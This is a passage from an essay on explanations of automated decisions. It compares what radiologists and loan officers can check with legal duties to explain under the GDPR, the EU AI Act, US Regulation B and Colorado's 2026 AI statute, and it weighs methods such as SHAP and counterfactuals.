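Other studies give this view more support. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used several types of explanation to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type let them verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but not errors in how the system combined the lesions into a stage. They placed the most trust in a different type, which resembled clinical reasoning. The experiment with Kannada digits, in which typical examples helped people recognise misread digits, also supports the idea that an explanation can expose a mistake if it gives the reader something to compare.

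An explanation that makes checking easy is of no use if people take it as a reason not to check. In the eye-tracking part of Chanda's second study, dermatologists examined images more intensively when they disagreed with the system. This suggests that hospitals could encourage checking by asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the advice, which would reveal more of these disagreements. This would take time, and doctors who are wrong in the same way as the system would still get no warning.

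A loan officer is in a harder position than a radiologist because the default she is assessing has not happened yet, so she has no image to check for it. She can easily check the record, though. If her screen showed the date of the applicant's recorded move and the source of that entry, she could learn with one phone call to the applicant that the new address was only a rented mailbox.

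## What the law requires people to be told

In the EU and the United States, the law requires a lender to give a refused applicant some information. Depending on the law, the lender may have to explain how the system reached its result, describe the main elements of the decision, give the principal reasons for it, or disclose little more than the fact that a machine was involved. A letter that satisfies one of these duties can fall well short of another.

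### The procedure actually applied

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and that an organisation makes solely by automated means. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that some scholars said in 2017 that it did not, partly because the law mentions that right explicitly only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't legally binding. Selbst and Powles thought the question was poorly framed, since the regulation's rights, taken together, required explanations in practice.

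The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, found her not creditworthy. Although the phone company made the refusal, the agency's score could still count as the automated decision. As Górski explains, the Court had ruled in 2023 that a score counts as one when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

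Austria's data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic to CK. The agency had told her the score and that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that it could withhold anything further as a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this information how the score had come about. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again.

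The second court found clear signs that the agency's account was wrong. The score it had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. An expert appointed by the court drew up a list of the least that the agency should tell her:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
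- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted the applicant to have a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. For the small lender, the first four items would fit on a postcard, and the applicant could work out her own score from them. For a neural network, those four items might run to thousands of numbers.

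The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can give her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the system used.

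The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept an account of how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation or a short series of them. The small lender could write: "We refused your application because you had both a missed payment and a recent move on file. If either had been absent, we would have approved it." This seems to meet every part of the test. A letter that mentioned only the move would be true but riskier, because the applicant could not tell from it that the missed payment had contributed to the refusal.

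Feature attributions are a poor fit, because the applicant would probably misjudge from her Shapley values what would have happened without the move. A stand-in model is acceptable only if somebody has checked that it matches the original, because the words "actually applied" in effect legally require faithfulness. General information about the model is not enough either, now that the right also covers the individual result. This makes it hard to maintain the position of earlier rulings, cited by Górski, in which an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court held that companies need only disclose the overall weights of the factors.

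CK still cannot check the explanation. The Austrian judges had asked whether she must be given enough information to establish that the decision was really based on it, and the Court of Justice did not require that much. She can see her data and the credit profile that the agency sent to the phone company, and the agency must explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it had shown her. But if the agency gives her another convincing but wrong explanation, she may be unable to tell.

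### When the formula is a secret

The Court of Justice has ruled that a company may not simply withhold an explanation because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because a country cannot decide the outcome of the weighing in advance.

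Before this ruling, Górski reports, courts in several EU countries required companies to name the categories of data, the main factors and the purpose of the model, but not to reveal source code or exact parameters. People had no right to enough detail to recalculate their score. American courts allowed more secrecy in the case of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They let its maker keep the method secret as long as the judge had separate grounds for the decision.

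Counterfactuals reduce the conflict, since one or two sentences about a single applicant reveal little about a large model. An official who has both the formula and the letter can also check whether the lender told the applicant the truth by running her file again without the move, which she cannot do herself.

### The main elements of the decision

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act created a second right. It lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about her, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must also have based it on a high-risk system from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring. The right applies even if a human made the final choice, so it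 still covers a loan refusal signed by an officer.

It is harder to say whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Article 86, so that article still applies from 2 August 2026.

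The right already exists on paper. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, and a lender could argue that no system is high-risk until that rule applies. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system went into service before December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only once they significantly change its design after that date. This covers every Annex III system in use today. Read literally, the amended Act means people can enforce the right to an explanation against almost nobody for another year. A court might decide that the exemption covers only the Chapter III duties, although the wording refers to the whole regulation. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by August 2030 in any case.

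Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring. Borrowers would rely instead on the Consumer Credit Directive, which, as adopted in 2023, countries must apply from 20 November 2026. The directive entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The assessment need only involve automated processing, a lower threshold than the GDPR's. But Górski may be too quick to exclude Article 86 altogether, because the words "only to the extent" could let it apply wherever the directive gives a borrower less.

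As for the method, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten of them from 1 to 5 on properties that they think the Act demands. For Article 86, these come down to faithfulness, robustness (small irrelevant changes should not alter the explanation) and brevity. Their formula turns the ratings into scores between 0 and 1. For four of the methods, it gives these results:

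| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues call the results indicators, not proof of compliance. The results are expert opinions, which the researchers reached by revising ChatGPT's first drafts. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness seems too generous. It implies that SHAP never leaves out a fact that mattered, but SHAP gave a value of 0 to the guarantor for the applicant whose guarantor decided her case.

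DiCE loses most of its points because it searches partly at random and can give a different answer each time. The small lender can list every possible change, so its counterfactuals never vary. Raising the stability rating from 1 to 5 to reflect this brings the overall score for counterfactuals to 0.84, which is higher than SHAP's. This ranking is therefore not a good reason for a lender to pick SHAP. The Anchors rule "if there is a missed payment and a recent move, refuse" already gives the refused applicant the main elements of the decision. The lender would only have to add that a formula produced the score and that the officer followed it.

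### How to read the output

Article 13 of the AI Act concerns professional users. According to Sovrano and colleagues, Articles 13 and 14 require the supplier of a high-risk system to provide instructions for use. The instructions describe the system's purpose, what it can and cannot do, how to interpret its output, and how people should supervise it. Both articles are in Chapter III, so the postponement applies to them.

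In this case the reader needs to understand both the system in general and single results. Sovrano and colleagues require a reasonably complete explanation here, but not a brief one. They again rank SHAP first, and suggest giving users simple rules or decision trees while keeping the SHAP results in the technical file. That division makes sense, because more than half of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed did not understand what the scores on charts of such results meant.

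Explanation methods cannot supply the most useful parts of such instructions. The doctors who followed a biased model needed to know which patients it was wrong about, which comes from testing. The loan officer needs to know what the supplier meant by "recent move". If the instructions define it as a change of home, she has a reason to ask why branches tick the box for people who have only rented a mailbox.

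From August 2028, a hospital that uses a program to read x-rays will receive instructions for use, but the patient will normally have no matching right under the AI Act to an explanation of her diagnosis. Article 86 covers only systems on the Annex III list, and a program that reads x-rays normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list.

### The principal reasons

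American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to send the applicant an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the specific, principal reasons for the decision or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The lender may not just say that she failed to reach the required score.

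The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to get from a score to reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, or with the average points of all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest behind are the principal reasons, and the commentary considers more than four unlikely to be helpful. If the small lender's eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the comparison looks like this:

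| Part of the formula | Refused applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady income | +20 | +20 | +10 |
| missed payment | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| missed payment and recent move together | −30 | 0 | −7.5 |

She falls behind only on the last line when compared with people who scored exactly 60. Compared with everyone, she falls behind by 22.5 points on that line and by 5 on the missed payment. Under both methods, the combination is the main reason, but the methods were designed for scorecards in which each fact has its own points, and the lender still has to put the combination into words. The people who just passed also had a missed payment, so the move sets her apart from them. If the lender ranked the facts by their Shapley values instead, the missed payment would come first.

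A lender also need not explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the commentary allows "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". She would learn from this that her address mattered, but not that the move counted only because of the missed payment, that she would have got the loan without it, or when it would stop counting. A notice that satisfies Regulation B could therefore fail the test that the Court of Justice set for CK's credit agency.

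Even a brief reason can expose an error. An applicant who has never moved, for example, will see that "length of residence" must be a mistake. If a notice leaves out the reasons, the applicant has to ask for them first.

### The part the machine played

Colorado is about to require less, but in many more fields. In 2024 the state passed an AI act that would have required companies to give people the reasons for unfavourable decisions and the degree to which AI had contributed. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the original act was due to start on 30 June, so it never took effect. The new act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the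 AI company xAI might delay it.

The new law covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. Companies must tell people that they use an automated system for these decisions. If the system materially influences an unfavourable decision, the company must give the person, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. A landlord could perhaps comply by writing that he had rejected a tenant and that a certain program's score had played a large part, without giving reasons. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt more detailed rules, which may require more.

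Borrowers are better off because federal law still entitles them to the principal reasons. Lenders can also use the federal notice to comply with the Colorado statute if it includes what the state requires.

Colorado does require an account of the principal factors behind an output, but for a human reviewer. People can ask for a human review of the decision where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and have enough information to understand those factors. The law also forbids the reviewer to "default to the system output". The experiments with doctors suggest that this ban on overreliance will be hard to obey, since people who relied too readily on a tool seemed unaware of it.

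The applicant can also have false data corrected, but not a score or a prediction. If her rented mailbox was wrongly recorded as a move, correcting the record may help her more than any explanation. If the lender ignores her, she cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

### Whether the reader has to understand

Górski fears that explanation rights will become "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but people learn nothing they can use. He reports that even lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, and that such explanations need instructions.

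The danger is real, but it is greater under some laws than others. Colorado's notice can fully serve its purpose even if the reader understands nothing about how the decision was made. A terse American notice gives a person enough information to spot an error, but not enough to plan. The Court of Justice set the most demanding standard, because it tied the explanation to what the person does next. It held that her right to contest the decision does not fully protect her if she cannot understand the reasons for it. A judge can therefore ask whether a given letter would have enabled her to contest the refusal, and can reject seven pages about a "naive Bayes classifier" even if they are accurate.

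Even so, the judge would be estimating how well an applicant would understand the letter. None of these duties obliges a lender to find out, although it could do so in an afternoon by showing the letter to twenty customers and asking them whether someone with a steady income, a missed payment and no recent move would get the loan. If most said no, the lender would know that it had disclosed its reasons without explaining them. The pension experiment suggests that asking customers whether they were satisfied with the letter would not be a substitute.

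An applicant who understands the letter may still be unable to dispute the decision, because she does not know why a move should count. Under the European data-protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, which Górski quotes, a company should say which categories of data it uses and "why these categories are considered pertinent". The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but the Court of Justice relied on them in CK's case. A program for explaining models cannot supply the lender's reason for considering a category pertinent. The lender would have to take that reason from the kind of documentation that Selbst and Barocas recommend, and the applicant could then dispute it.
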